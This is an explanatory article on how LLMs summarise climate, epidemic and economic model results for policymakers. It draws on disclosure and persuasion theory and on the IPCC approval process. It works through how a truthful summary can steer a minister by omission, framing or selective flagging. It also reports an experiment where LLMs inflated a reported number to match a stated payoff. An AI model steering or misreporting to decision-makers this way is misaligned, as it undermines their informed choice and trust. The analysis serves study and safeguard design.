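# AI intermediaries between quantitative models and the people making policy decisions

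## How model results reach decision-makers and where AI enters

An AI intermediary is an AI system that turns the results of a quantitative model into the text a minister or official reads before making a decision. A quantitative model is a set of equations or rules, usually written as a computer program, that turns assumptions into numbers about a climate, an epidemic or an economy. Modellers, civil servants, scientific advisers and journalists have long conveyed the results of such models to the people who act on them. Since about 2022, large language models (LLMs) have taken over parts of that work. LLMs are AI systems that learn from text and can write summaries, answer questions and operate other software.

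### Runs, ensembles and scenarios

A model run is one execution of a model with one set of assumptions. If modellers assume a more infectious virus and run the model again, they get a different number of deaths. An ensemble is a set of runs or models, and modellers use the spread of its results to express uncertainty. A scenario is a set of assumptions about the future on which they run the model, such as schools closing in January or emissions halving by 2050. Scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts", according to the glossary in *AR6 SYR Annex I* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. *Chapter 5* of an independent report by British officials and scientists for future chief medical officers and scientific advisers (updated in 2023) describes how hard it was to get this distinction across to decision-makers, the press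 and the public during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Some of the uncertainty in a model's results comes from its inputs. When the Omicron variant appeared in South Africa in November 2021, it seemed to cause milder disease, but UK modellers could not tell whether that would hold in a country with a different age structure and vaccination history. Climate modellers face a similar problem because tiny differences in the starting state of the atmosphere and ocean grow into different weather for years afterwards. They measure the effect by running one model many times from slightly different starting states. According to Ouranos' *Ensembles of climate simulations*, most ensembles of this type have at least fifty runs, all using the same greenhouse gas scenario. In a hundred-run example from *Chapter 1* of the IPCC's sixth assessment of the physical science, some runs show Arctic sea ice growing over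 one eleven-year period, although the ensemble's long-term trend is a decline. Better data can narrow the uncertainty about a virus but usually cannot remove this internal variability of the climate.

The structure of the model may also be wrong. Modellers probe this by comparing models built by different groups, but the spread between models is an imperfect guide to this uncertainty. Climate models share ideas and do not fully represent tipping points, so the truth may lie outside their range. The spread can also be too wide. The newest generation of models gives a broader range for equilibrium climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) than the IPCC judges very likely after weighing all the evidence.

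Which scenario comes true depends largely on what people decide to do, and the common climate scenarios are not assigned probabilities.

*Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) credits Hawkins and Sutton with splitting climate uncertainty into internal variability, model and scenario. That split made it possible to ask which source matters at which time horizon. For annual mean temperature, *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) reports that internal variability plays a large role up to about 15 years ahead. Differences between models dominate at 30 to 40 years, and the choice of scenario dominates in many regions by the end of the century. The IPCC's *The ‘cascade of uncertainties’ in CMIP6 projections* shows these uncertainties as a branching tree, from scenario to model to individual run. A briefing that reduces the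 tree to "2 to 4 degrees" has merged at least two of these sources, so its reader can't tell whether the range reflects ignorance about physics or a choice that governments still have to make.

### From raw output to a decision

The raw output of quantitative models is mostly tables, which ministers do not read. HM Treasury's *Policy Engine UK*, a transparency record from December 2024, describes the output of PolicyEngine, an open-source model of taxes and benefits that the Treasury was then exploring but not using. The output consists of rows of income and tax figures for each person or household, listed under anonymous identity numbers next to the inputs used to calculate them.

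Analysts turn the model output into a technical report. They add up the rows, keep medians and ranges, and describe their methods and assumptions. The report leaves out the individual runs and households and, where several groups have modelled the same thing, some of the disagreement between them. From around May 2020 the UK's pandemic modelling group, SPI-M-O, statistically combined at least three models, and often more than ten, with equal weight into one consensus range for the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. *Chapter 5* defends the practice, with good reason, as protection against coding errors and the biases of any one model. It also notes that a consensus plays down the numbers in favour of qualitative insights, so the reader gets a more reliable result with less detail.

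A summary leaves out the methods, the tests of how results change under other assumptions, and most of the caveats. The best-known such summary in climate policy is the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line. In the UK during Covid-19, SPI-M-O's consensus informed the advice of SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies.

The briefing note is shorter still and ties a few numbers to the options being considered. It leaves out scenarios that nobody is proposing, and often the ranges too. Advice at this last stage may be partly spoken. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2024) told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that SAGE's advice reached central government through the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and the Chief Medical Officer. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) calls Scotland's chief medical officer the "main translator of scientific information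 and debate for decision-makers". In Wales, the chief medical officer gave the Cabinet oral updates as well as written notes that became part of the Cabinet papers. Ministers could question these advisers and judge the answers partly by who gave them.

At the point of decision, only one option remains, and decision-makers bring in considerations the model did not include. An epidemic model provides no way to weigh deaths from infection against lost schooling or income. The UK inquiry concluded that ministers had lacked proper economic and social modelling to consider alongside the epidemiology. Prime Minister Keir Starmer acknowledged this conclusion in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 20th November 2025* (2025).

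Officials also influence the modelling. Early in the pandemic, they asked SPI-M-O to predict the future, which it could not do. Policy officials supplied some of the modellers' assumptions, such as the speed of the vaccine rollout, so a result may depend on a choice that someone in government made before the model was run.

British government guidance is meant to keep caveats attached to model results as they reach decision-makers. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) requires analysts to describe the limits of their analysis. It recommends, on a comply-or-explain basis, that the person who commissioned the work understand and apply those limits, and that someone check the communication for "an accurate reflection of the analytical results". This check is sensible, but a text can pass it and still have many other problems.

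### Where an LLM can enter

The most obvious place for AI to enter is after the technical report is written, when an official asks an LLM to condense two hundred pages into one. The LLM has only what the report includes, so it cannot restore a discarded model run, but it can drop a caveat that the report's authors thought essential. Anyone checking the summary can at least compare it with the full report.

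An LLM can also be used earlier, to write the first prose description of a model's raw output. Giabbanelli and Agrawal (2025), in *Towards Personalized Explanations for Health Simulations*, date the first work of this type in health to 2022, when researchers used GPT-3, an early LLM, to explain models of obesity and suicide. The models were too large to enter whole, so the researchers split them into pieces, which lost some of the content before GPT-3 processed it. Later systems produced fluent paragraphs with high coverage of the source. There is demand for such text, as research that Giabbanelli and Agrawal cite found that participants did not want to scan "a multitude of tables". Giabbanelli and Agrawal propose tailoring the text, with bullet points and business language for hospital administrators and clinical terms for medical staff. But they also report that no study had yet examined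 which parts of a simulation a given audience should get. Until one does, the LLM, or whoever writes its instructions, determines what to leave out for each audience.

Answering an official's questions is a different job, because the question does much of the selecting. Someone who asks how many deaths a full closure would prevent may hear nothing about a partial one. PolicyEngine has a feature of this type. As Society in Silico's *AI Enters the Picture* recounts, its "Explain with AI" button passes every step of a benefit calculation to an LLM, which explains the result and can take follow-up questions. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code Demos* likewise describes people using it to explore "what-if" cases. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) is less comfortable with the format. It argues that a question-and-answer interface makes a simulation feel like something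 to consult for answers, and that policymakers then have to work against the interface if they want to explore the range of possible outcomes. The argument concerns simulations whose inhabitants are themselves LLMs, but it seems to carry over to an official questioning an ordinary epidemic model. (LLMs that play the people inside a simulation are a separate subject with its own large literature, which Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, review.)

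Finally, the LLM can choose and run the simulations. An LLM that takes several steps on its own is called an AI agent. It translates a question, such as what would happen if a tax credit became fully refundable, into simulation settings, runs the simulation, collects the numbers and writes them up. In late 2024 the PolicyEngine team tried three such agents together, one to fetch data, one to write the analysis and one to produce the report. According to Society in Silico, they matched manual work on standard analyses but made mistakes where benefits interact, coding each programme correctly but missing how one tapers off against another. In *EpiWorld* (2026), a newer prototype, an LLM proposes epidemic measures and tests them on a learned model of how the epidemic would respond. Having the LLM choose and run the simulations is the hardest arrangement for a reader to check, because if the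 agent never ran a scenario, there are no results to compare the text with.

PolicyEngine's developers follow a rule that the model does the arithmetic and the LLM only explains it, and users can inspect the underlying calculation. The rule is a good defence against invented numbers, but it doesn't determine which of the model's results the reader sees.

### How an accurate summary can favour one option

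Suppose a government faces an epidemic and has three options. All the figures here are invented.

| Option | Median deaths | 90% range | Cost of closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 12,000 | 4,000 to 31,000 | none |
| Partial closures | 7,000 | 2,500 to 19,000 | 3 billion |
| Full closure | 4,000 | 1,500 to 11,000 | 9 billion |

The 90% range excludes the lowest and highest 5% of runs, so one in twenty runs with no measures ends above 31,000 deaths.

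A summary that reads "full closure cuts deaths by 90%" contradicts the table, so anyone who has the table can catch the error. A reader can miss any of the following faults even after checking the summary against the table.

Framing is the choice of how to present a set of facts. "Full closure saves 8,000 lives" and "4,000 people die even under full closure" use the same median estimates. If readers of one sentence decide differently from readers of the other, the difference is a framing effect.

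Selective omission means leaving out results or caveats so that what remains is true but favours one conclusion. People do this without AI. *Chapter 5* criticises many news outlets for concentrating on the most pessimistic of the scenarios that four modelling groups produced for the UK in autumn 2020.

Overgeneralisation means making a broader claim than the source does. For example, "Closures cut epidemic deaths by two thirds" presents one model's result for one epidemic as a general law, which might be true but which the table does not support.

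Steering means moving a reader towards one option, whether or not anyone intends it. Framing, omission, overgeneralisation and plain errors can all steer. Because steering is an effect on the reader, nobody can establish it from the text alone. Comparing the text with its source can show that a range is missing, but finding out whether the omission affected readers requires looking at their choices.

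Here are three one-sentence summaries of the table, each of them accurate:

- "Full closure would cut deaths by two thirds compared with no measures."
- "Going from partial to full closure would cost 2 million for each further death averted."
- "The median estimates are 12,000 deaths with no measures, 7,000 with partial closures costing 3 billion and 4,000 with full closure costing 9 billion."

The sentence about two thirds favours full closure. It is fairly robust, since the reduction is between 60% and 70% whether one compares the medians, the lower ends of the ranges or the upper ends. But it leaves out the cost, and the fact that partial closures avert 5,000 deaths, compared with 8,000 under full closure, for a third of the money.

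The sentence about 2 million makes partial closures look better. It divides the 6 billion extra cost of full closure by the 3,000 additional deaths averted. An economist would call this the right comparison for someone choosing between partial and full closure, but the result looks much less certain when the ranges are included. If the epidemic turns out badly under every option, full closure averts 8,000 more deaths than partial closures (19,000 less 11,000), at a cost of 750,000 per additional death averted. If it turns out mildly, full closure averts only 1,000 more deaths, at 6 million each.

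The medians-only sentence favours doing nothing, although it looks the most neutral. Suppose hospitals can cope with an epidemic of up to 20,000 deaths. All three medians fall below that limit, so taking no measures, the free option, seems tolerable. The ranges show that deaths could far exceed the limit without measures, while the upper end for partial closures is 19,000, just under it. The IPCC calls such results "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" and holds that risk assessments should consider them.

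Whether real ministers would follow these pulls is an empirical question, and different kinds of evidence cover different steps between model and decision. Formal accounts of persuasion model how an idealised reader chooses after reading a text. They can prove that steering is possible, but not show how often it happens. The historical record of human-written summaries runs from technical report to briefing and sometimes to the decision, but the intermediary is a person. Experiments on readers isolate the effect of wording on choices, but the participants are usually not ministers and have nothing at stake. Audits systematically compare many summaries with their sources, so they cover only the step from report to summary. Prototypes test whether an AI agent can get from a question to a model run and a written answer. Evidence from governments shows which tools officials use, but seldom shows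 which sentence changed a decision. Few studies follow a result all the way from model run through AI summary to official decision.

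## How an accurate summary can still steer a choice

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how someone with information can influence someone who must decide without it. Most of their examples involve sellers, prosecutors and company managers, but the results are theorems, so they also apply to a person or LLM summarising model runs for a minister if the assumptions hold. It is hard to judge whether ministers and LLMs meet those assumptions.

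### Leaving out bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that may hold anything from no apples to 100. The buyer knows the seller has counted the apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer told "at least six" concludes there are exactly six. The seller therefore can't gain by being vague and might as well state the true number.

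Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. The proof assumes that true statements are easy to check and that the buyer knows which pieces of data the salesman holds. Milgrom admits that this is extreme, since the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know".

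Assuming the worst about missing information requires knowing which way the writer leans. A buyer can do this when an apple seller doesn't give a count, because apple sellers always want buyers to expect more apples. The lean of an LLM's summary is rarely obvious, so a minister who notices a missing range can't tell whether the omitted result would have helped or hurt the case for closing schools.

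A length limit hides information even when the reader knows which way the summary leans. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the salesman always reports the most favourable items. Suppose a technical report has 20 findings and the summary has room for five. A rational reader infers that the other 15 are no more favourable than the least favourable of the five, but can't distinguish between two reports with the same top five, however much the rest differ. The theorem treats the findings as independent draws, whereas the outputs of an epidemic model are closely related, so a real reader might infer somewhat more.

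Hiding also works when the reader can't distinguish it from ignorance. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's earnings. One answer, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate it, is that an informed manager can pretend to be uninformed. They give an equation, based on later work by Jung and Kwon, for the point at which the writer switches from silence to disclosure. Without any direct cost of disclosing, it reads:

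```
q × (E(x) − τ) = (1 − q) × ∫ F(x) dx, integrated up to τ
```

Here x is the result that the writer may know, E(x) is its average, F(x) is the probability of a result no higher than x, q is the probability that the writer knows nothing, and τ is the switching point, below which the writer hides every result.

For example, suppose the benefit of a policy is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and the reader thinks there is a one in four chance that nobody has estimated it. The equation gives τ = 33. In half of the cases where the writer is silent, no estimate exists and the benefit averages 50, while in the other half the writer is hiding an estimate, and these average about 17. The reader sensibly treats silence as 33, so a writer who favours the policy and has an estimate of 20 does better to leave it out. If the chance that no estimate exists falls to 1 in 100, hiding an estimate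 helps the writer only when it is below about 9.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reports a common theme in later research, that full disclosure fails when the writer can't prove a lack of evidence. Readers of AI summaries often face this problem. If a summary gives no range, the modellers may never have calculated one, or the technical report or the LLM may have left it out. Attaching the report lets readers find out which happened, but they have to read it.

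Actual disclosure doesn't always follow these theorems. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their theory to company earnings forecasts, they found many firms volunteering bad news, which the older theories that assume a fixed cost of disclosure rule out. They attribute this to disclosure costs that vary from firm to firm and that outsiders can't see.

### Persuading a reader who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a writer can steer even a reader who knows exactly how the writer selects information. "Bayesian" here means that the reader updates beliefs by the rules of probability. In the paper's example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to design the investigation, reports its result honestly, and can still get 60% of defendants convicted.

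Suppose a model predicts that hospitals will overflow in 30 of 100 regions. The minister knows the total but not which regions, and will act on a warning if at least half of such warnings are right. Without a summary, the minister acts nowhere, since the chance of overflow in any given region is only 30%. A summariser that named only the 30 regions would get action in those 30. But a summariser trying to get as much action as possible can also flag 30 of the other 70. Half of the 60 warnings are still right, so the minister acts on all of them.

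If the flag means "at risk", nobody has lied. Even a minister who knows about the 30 extra regions has no reason to ignore a flag, because the warnings meet the minister's own standard. Yet the flags don't increase the number of right decisions. With no summary, doing nothing is right in 70 regions. With the flags, the minister is right in the 40 unflagged regions and 30 of the flagged ones, which is also 70. With the full list, the minister would have made the right decision in all 100.

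The summariser can't flag more than 60 regions, because a rational reader's beliefs must average to their starting belief. Here 40% of regions drop to a 0% chance of overflow and 60% rise to a 50% chance, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The limit is therefore the number of real cases divided by the share of warnings the reader requires to be right. If the minister required three quarters to be right, the summariser could flag only 40 regions. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the writer gains whenever the reader would not already do what the writer wants and a slight change in belief would not change the reader's action. Many government decisions meet these conditions because they are choices between a few options and a default.

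### Whether an LLM's reporting rule is fixed and known

All this assumes that the writer is committed to the rule for turning results into flags. *Information Bargaining* (2025) splits this assumption into three parts: the writer chooses a rule before learning the facts, tells the reader what it is, and then follows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider the assumption reasonable where, for example, the law requires disclosure or researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone.

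An LLM with a fixed prompt (its written instructions) does best on choosing the rule in advance. If a ministry writes the prompt in January and the model results arrive in March, nobody has tailored the prompt to the results. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) treats the prompt as the writer's strategy in this way, for instance by varying how much detail an LLM-written recommendation letter gives about a student. But a prompt such as "summarise the main risks in one page" doesn't settle how many safe regions get flagged. That number also depends on the LLM and may change when the developer updates it.

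Most real uses would probably not tell the reader enough. Showing the minister the prompt isn't enough, because the minister needs to know that half the flagged regions are safe. Someone could find this out by running the LLM on several hundred old reports and counting, which is an advantage the LLM has over a human adviser. Until someone does, the minister has to guess. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) has the LLM state its reporting rule in the text. This would help if the LLM follows the rule, but the reader can't check that from the text alone.

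An official who dislikes a summary can also break the rule by generating another one and passing that on. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a similar case. A central bank sometimes follows its official reporting rule and sometimes releases whatever message a political leader wants, and a firm deciding how much to invest can't tell which has happened. A government could guard against this by registering the prompt and the LLM version before the quantitative model runs, and by logging every summary.

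*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that LLM advisers can't commit to a rule that outsiders can verify, and that an older theory called cheap talk fits them better. In cheap talk, the writer sees the facts and can send any message, true or false, without penalty. When the writer and reader want different things, only coarse messages are believable. The researchers gave LLMs a number between 0 and 1 and told them their payoff was highest if the reader acted on a slightly larger number. If the larger number is 0.12 higher, the most informative message the theory allows is whether the original number is above or below 0.26.

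The LLMs followed a much simpler rule and stated the true number plus the gap. On a scale where 1 means that the message reveals everything, they scored about 0.82 at that gap, while theory predicts 0.18 (the LLM score excludes one model that often broke the required format). Telling them to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference, so the rule was fairly stable, at least in a game with one number. A reader's estimate will be 0.12 too high every time unless the reader knows the rule and subtracts the gap.

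A summariser who hasn't committed to a reporting rule can still get the minister to act in all 60 regions. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies writers who learn the facts first and may then make any true statement, however vague. When the reader has two options and the facts vary finely enough, such a writer can do as well as one bound by a rule. Two categories, overflow and no overflow, are too coarse for this. But suppose the model forecasts peak occupancy for each region, with 30 regions above 100% of capacity and another 30 between 80% and 100%. The summariser can then flag all 60 as "above 80% of capacity". Every flag is true, half of the flagged regions overflow, and the minister acts in all of them.

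Grossman's apple buyer would not have been misled by this, because the buyer pays a little more for each extra apple, whereas the minister either acts or doesn't. Once the minister is going to act on "above 80%", the summariser gains nothing by saying "above 100%", so the absence of the higher figure is not a warning sign. But Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, find that the same situation can support full disclosure, heavy withholding and outcomes in between. A minister who refuses to act on anything but exact forecasts would push the summariser towards giving them.

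Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication serves the summariser better than commitment, so 60 is the ceiling for any rational reader who starts from the right total. That ceiling doesn't apply if a minister takes every flag as a firm forecast, in which case the summariser could flag all 100.

### Supplying the interpretation

In the theories discussed so far, the writer controls which facts the reader gets. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) consider a reader who already has all the data and a persuader who only offers a way to interpret it. (They call an interpretation a "model", but it need not involve equations.) If infections fell after schools closed, one interpretation is that the closures worked, and another is that the wave had already peaked. In their theory, the reader adopts a new interpretation if it makes the data more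 probable than the old one did, and then updates their beliefs rationally, assuming the new interpretation is true.

This puts an easily calculated limit on persuasion. Suppose the minister initially gives closures a 20% chance of working, and the minister's own interpretation made the observed fall in infections 25% probable. The persuader's interpretation must make the fall at least that probable. The most persuasive interpretation in favor of closures is that the fall was certain if they work and 6.25% probable if they don't, which gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Under that interpretation, the minister's belief that closures work rises to 0.2 / 0.25, or 80%. If the minister's own interpretation had made the fall 50% probable, the persuader could have raised that belief to only 40%.

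Readers who find the data baffling are easier to persuade than readers who already understand it well. This is a concern for model results, because officials seldom have a ready explanation for why one modelling group's runs differ from another's. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that persuaders do better when they can send each reader a private, tailored message, and LLMs make such messages very easy to produce.

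The theory probably makes persuasion look too easy, because it assumes that readers judge an interpretation only by how well it fits the data and don't ask whether someone built it after seeing the data, or why. A government statistician would ask both. Checking the summary's numbers against the technical report would not expose a wrong explanation, because the numbers could all still be correct.

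### What wording adds

A rational reader would treat "4,000 people die" and "8,000 people are saved" alike if both follow from the same table. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds a step to Bayesian persuasion to account for readers who don't. The writer first chooses a framing, which shifts the reader's starting belief in a way that need not follow the rules of probability. The writer then sends a signal, such as a flag, and the reader updates the shifted belief using Bayes' rule.

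In the example of the 100 regions, this lets the summariser flag more than the earlier maximum of 60. Suppose an alarming opening paragraph raises the minister's starting belief from 30% to 40%, while the model's results stay the same. The summariser can now flag 76 regions, the 30 real cases and 46 of the other 70. The minister calculates that a flagged region's chance of overflowing is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 46/70), or just over 50%, and acts in all 76. Only 30 of the 76 warnings (39%) are right, so the minister has unknowingly broken their own standard.

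The ten-point shift is invented, and the example's outcome depends on its size. Dütting and colleagues used LLMs to estimate how the framing of advertising slogans changes beliefs, but they call that part of their work preliminary. They also prove that choosing the best framing for a fixed signalling rule is computationally hard, and that a tiny error about a framing's effect can change the outcome abruptly, as when a minister who would act at 50% does nothing at 49%. Choosing the framing and the signalling rule together is easier. Their theory leaves out framings that change how bad an outcome feels rather than how likely it seems, which may matter more when the numbers are deaths.

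Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, who also ran an experiment with medically trained participants, offer a way to measure the damage. They say that rhetorical misalignment occurs when people decide worse after reading an AI system's text than a rational reader would with the same information. In slightly simplified notation:

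```
loss(ℓ) = R∗(ℓ) − R(ℓ)

R∗(ℓ) = E[ r( a(x₀, x₁), Y ) ]
R(ℓ)  = E[ r( ã(x₀, x₁), Y ) ]
```

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | the rule that turns information into wording | the LLM's way of writing up the forecasts |
| x₀, x₁ | what the reader can already see, and what the AI system adds | the national total, and the regional forecasts |
| Y | the true state, 1 or 0 | whether the region overflows |
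| a | the action of a rational reader | act exactly where the forecast shows overflow |
| ã | the action of the actual reader after reading the text | whatever the minister does |
| r | the payoff from an action in a given state | +1 for acting where needed, −1 for acting where not, 0 for not acting |
| E | the average over all cases, weighted by their true probabilities | the average over the 100 regions |
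| R∗(ℓ), R(ℓ) | the average payoffs of the rational and the actual reader | see below |

Suppose the summary lists the 30 regions correctly, but in alarming language. A rational reader acts in those 30 and earns 30/100, so R∗ is 0.3. The actual minister is alarmed and also acts in 20 other regions, so R is (30 − 20)/100, or 0.1, and the loss is 0.2. Cheng and colleagues also compare both readers with a minister who has no AI text. That minister acts nowhere and earns 0, so the summary still helped. If the wording had prompted action in 40 extra regions, R would be −0.1 and the minister would have been better off without the summary.

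The rational reader in the formula uses everything the AI system knew, so the loss includes the effect of what the text omits as well as the effect of its wording. To isolate wording, Cheng and colleagues gave several LLMs the same list of medical facts to write up. Another LLM then answered exam questions from each text twice, once instructed to reason rationally and once instructed to imitate human biases. The two answers differed in 1.1% of cases with GPT-5.1's texts, and in 9.9% when GPT-5.1 also chose which facts to include. This rate rose for most of the LLMs, though not for all the small ones. Since the readers were simulated, this is only a hint that selection may matter more than phrasing in texts by stronger LLMs.

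A medical exam question has a correct answer, so the payoff r is easy to specify. Setting r for a minister's decision requires judging how many needless closures are as bad as one overwhelmed hospital. People disagree about that, and no model can settle the disagreement.

### Whether any summary can be neutral

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that the same disagreement arises within the science itself. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug isn't toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

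In the hospital example, someone who has to write either "this region will overflow" or "this region will not" should write the warning when the probability of overflow is at least F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed overflow. The model estimates the probability, but not F or M. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half, which is the minister's standard above. If a missed overflow is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one tenth.

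Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extends the argument to steps in research that come well before the conclusion. Pathologists who looked at the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which showed tumours. Whoever classifies a borderline slide risks either a false alarm or a missed danger. Douglas thinks values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not replace evidence.

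Betz replies in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can avoid the problem by hedging. They can say that a region will probably overflow, that it might, or that it will if infections keep doubling every week. A sufficiently hedged claim is as certain as everyday facts nobody doubts, so scientists can assert it without weighing possible errors. The policymaker then decides what to do with a probability or a possibility. Rudner had anticipated a version of this and answered that "the probability is 60%" is itself a hypothesis that someone has to accept. Betz can answer by hedging again, with "between 40% and 80%". This seems a good defence in a two-hundred-page technical report, which always has room for another qualification.

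Hedging every finding works much less well on one page. Suppose the limit is 400 words and the report has twelve important findings. If a bare finding needs 20 words, and one with its range, main assumption and level of confidence needs 50, hedging all twelve would take 600 words. The writer can include all twelve and hedge five, or hedge eight and drop four. To decide which findings to hedge or drop, the writer has to ask which misunderstanding would do most harm, which is Rudner's question applied to what to print rather than what to believe.

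A defender of Betz could shorten the hedges by making the claims vaguer. "Some hospitals may come under pressure" is short and almost certainly true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between partial and full closures. Standard terms such as "likely" also save space, but Steele argued in 2012 that fitting a detailed judgement into a few fixed categories requires its own value judgements.

A better defence is to have the minister say in advance what matters most, such as deaths and hospital capacity, so that the writer can select results by the minister's values instead of their own. This keeps the writer fairly neutral about known concerns, but it doesn't help with results that nobody thought to ask about, which are often the ones a minister most needs to see. On balance, Betz's argument holds for the technical report but not for its one-page summary.

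Having an LLM write the summary doesn't avoid the choice of which hedges to keep. An instruction to "keep it to one page" forces some out, and which ones depends on the LLM's training and the rest of the prompt. Even if nobody judged which errors matter, the summary has the same effect as if someone had.

### Two accounts of what an adviser should do

If selection can't be neutral, an adviser needs some other standard. In *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) distinguishes advisers by how they affect the range of choice. An issue advocate narrows it by arguing for one option, while an honest broker widens or at least clarifies it by setting out the available options so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values. Pielke especially criticizes advocates who present their preferred policy as what the science requires. He doesn't expect one person to manage honest brokering alone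 and thinks a committee with varied views will often do it better.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of Pathways*, argue that facts and values are too entangled for experts to supply only the facts and leave the values to politicians, because people revise their goals when they learn what reaching them would involve. Edenhofer had co-chaired the IPCC working group on cutting emissions, where policy choices also affect land use, energy prices and who pays. Someone may favour a strict temperature limit, for example, until they see how much farmland would be needed for energy crops. Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore recommend that assessments map several alternative pathways, each with its goals, means, side effects and disputed value assumptions, and that the map be revised with the people affected as they respond to it.

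Pielke's standard is easier to apply to a summary. If there are three options for responding to an epidemic, a reader can check whether the summary includes all three, with comparable figures for each. But someone still has to decide which options count as available, and a summary can list them all while its opening sentence favours one. Edenhofer and Kowarsch deal more directly with values, but their map requires modellers to have run the alternative pathways. The map also won't fit on one page, although a minister could explore it in parts by asking an LLM questions.

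## What happened when people summarised climate models

The most closely studied summaries of model results are the IPCC's Summaries for Policymakers (SPMs). The IPCC has completed six assessments of climate research since 1990, and each time its authors have had to condense thousands of pages, many of them about ensembles and scenarios, into something short enough for officials to read. An AI summariser should be judged against this record, because people also select and rephrase, and nobody has a perfect summary to use as a standard.

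### How governments approve an SPM

A full assessment has volumes on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. Each volume has long chapters, a Technical Summary and an SPM. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Governments then send written comments on a draft SPM, and the authors revise it. The fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions received more than 38,000 comments, according to IISD's record of the meeting that approved the volume, *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The IPCC still uses this procedure, and in 2026 it gave experts until 25 September to register as reviewers of its next report on the physical science.

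Delegates and authors then meet for about a week and go through the SPM sentence by sentence. Delegates from 107 countries attended in 2014. When a delegate objects, the authors explain the sentence or propose new wording on the spot, and the text passes only by consensus. The authors have some protection because the SPM must agree with the underlying report, as *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) explains. If no wording satisfies everyone, the meeting can delete the passage. Such deletions do not affect the chapters or the Technical Summary, according to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

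After governments approve an IPCC Summary for Policymakers (SPM), authors edit the full report to match it, a practice that people involved call "trickle-back". When the IPCC accepted the 2014 SPM, it also noted changes to the underlying assessment "to ensure consistency". Anyone who later compares the two published texts may therefore miss a disagreement that existed before the full report was edited.

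### What approval adds and removes

Mach and colleagues compared the drafts and final versions of the eight SPMs in the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. For the 2014 SPM on impacts, the researchers also classified the purposes of all 886 changes. The SPM's authors made 598 changes before the meeting, mostly for clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The 288 changes during the meeting were more often about policy relevance (15% of purposes, against 6% before it) and about emphasis or balance (17% against 12%). Only about 5% of all purposes concerned how heavily to qualify a claim.

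So government pressure mostly makes an SPM longer and more explicit, whereas a one-page limit forces an LLM to cut. But Mach and colleagues did not measure whether the changes made climate change sound more or less serious. They also relied on their own knowledge of the drafting to judge the purpose of each change. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote the SPM on impacts. He calls the approval process "a little jewel" in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* (Inside Climate News).

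Even contested passages often got longer. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the carbon budget, the idea that warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. According to *Changing climate change*, it was among the most controversial topics at the meeting and reportedly the last part of that SPM to be approved. The final text on cumulative emissions was still 90% longer than the draft version.

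The record of the 2014 meeting shows how such bargaining changed individual numbers and caveats. The draft stated with high confidence that more than half of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, had been emitted in the last 40 years. China questioned the high confidence, and the approved sentence said "about half" and omitted the tonnages. In a paragraph on warming without further climate policy, delegates restored the median projections because Saint Lucia and Norway considered them relevant to policy. At China's suggestion, they also deleted the statement that "higher temperatures cannot be excluded", which left a range of temperatures without an explicit warning that it might be too low.

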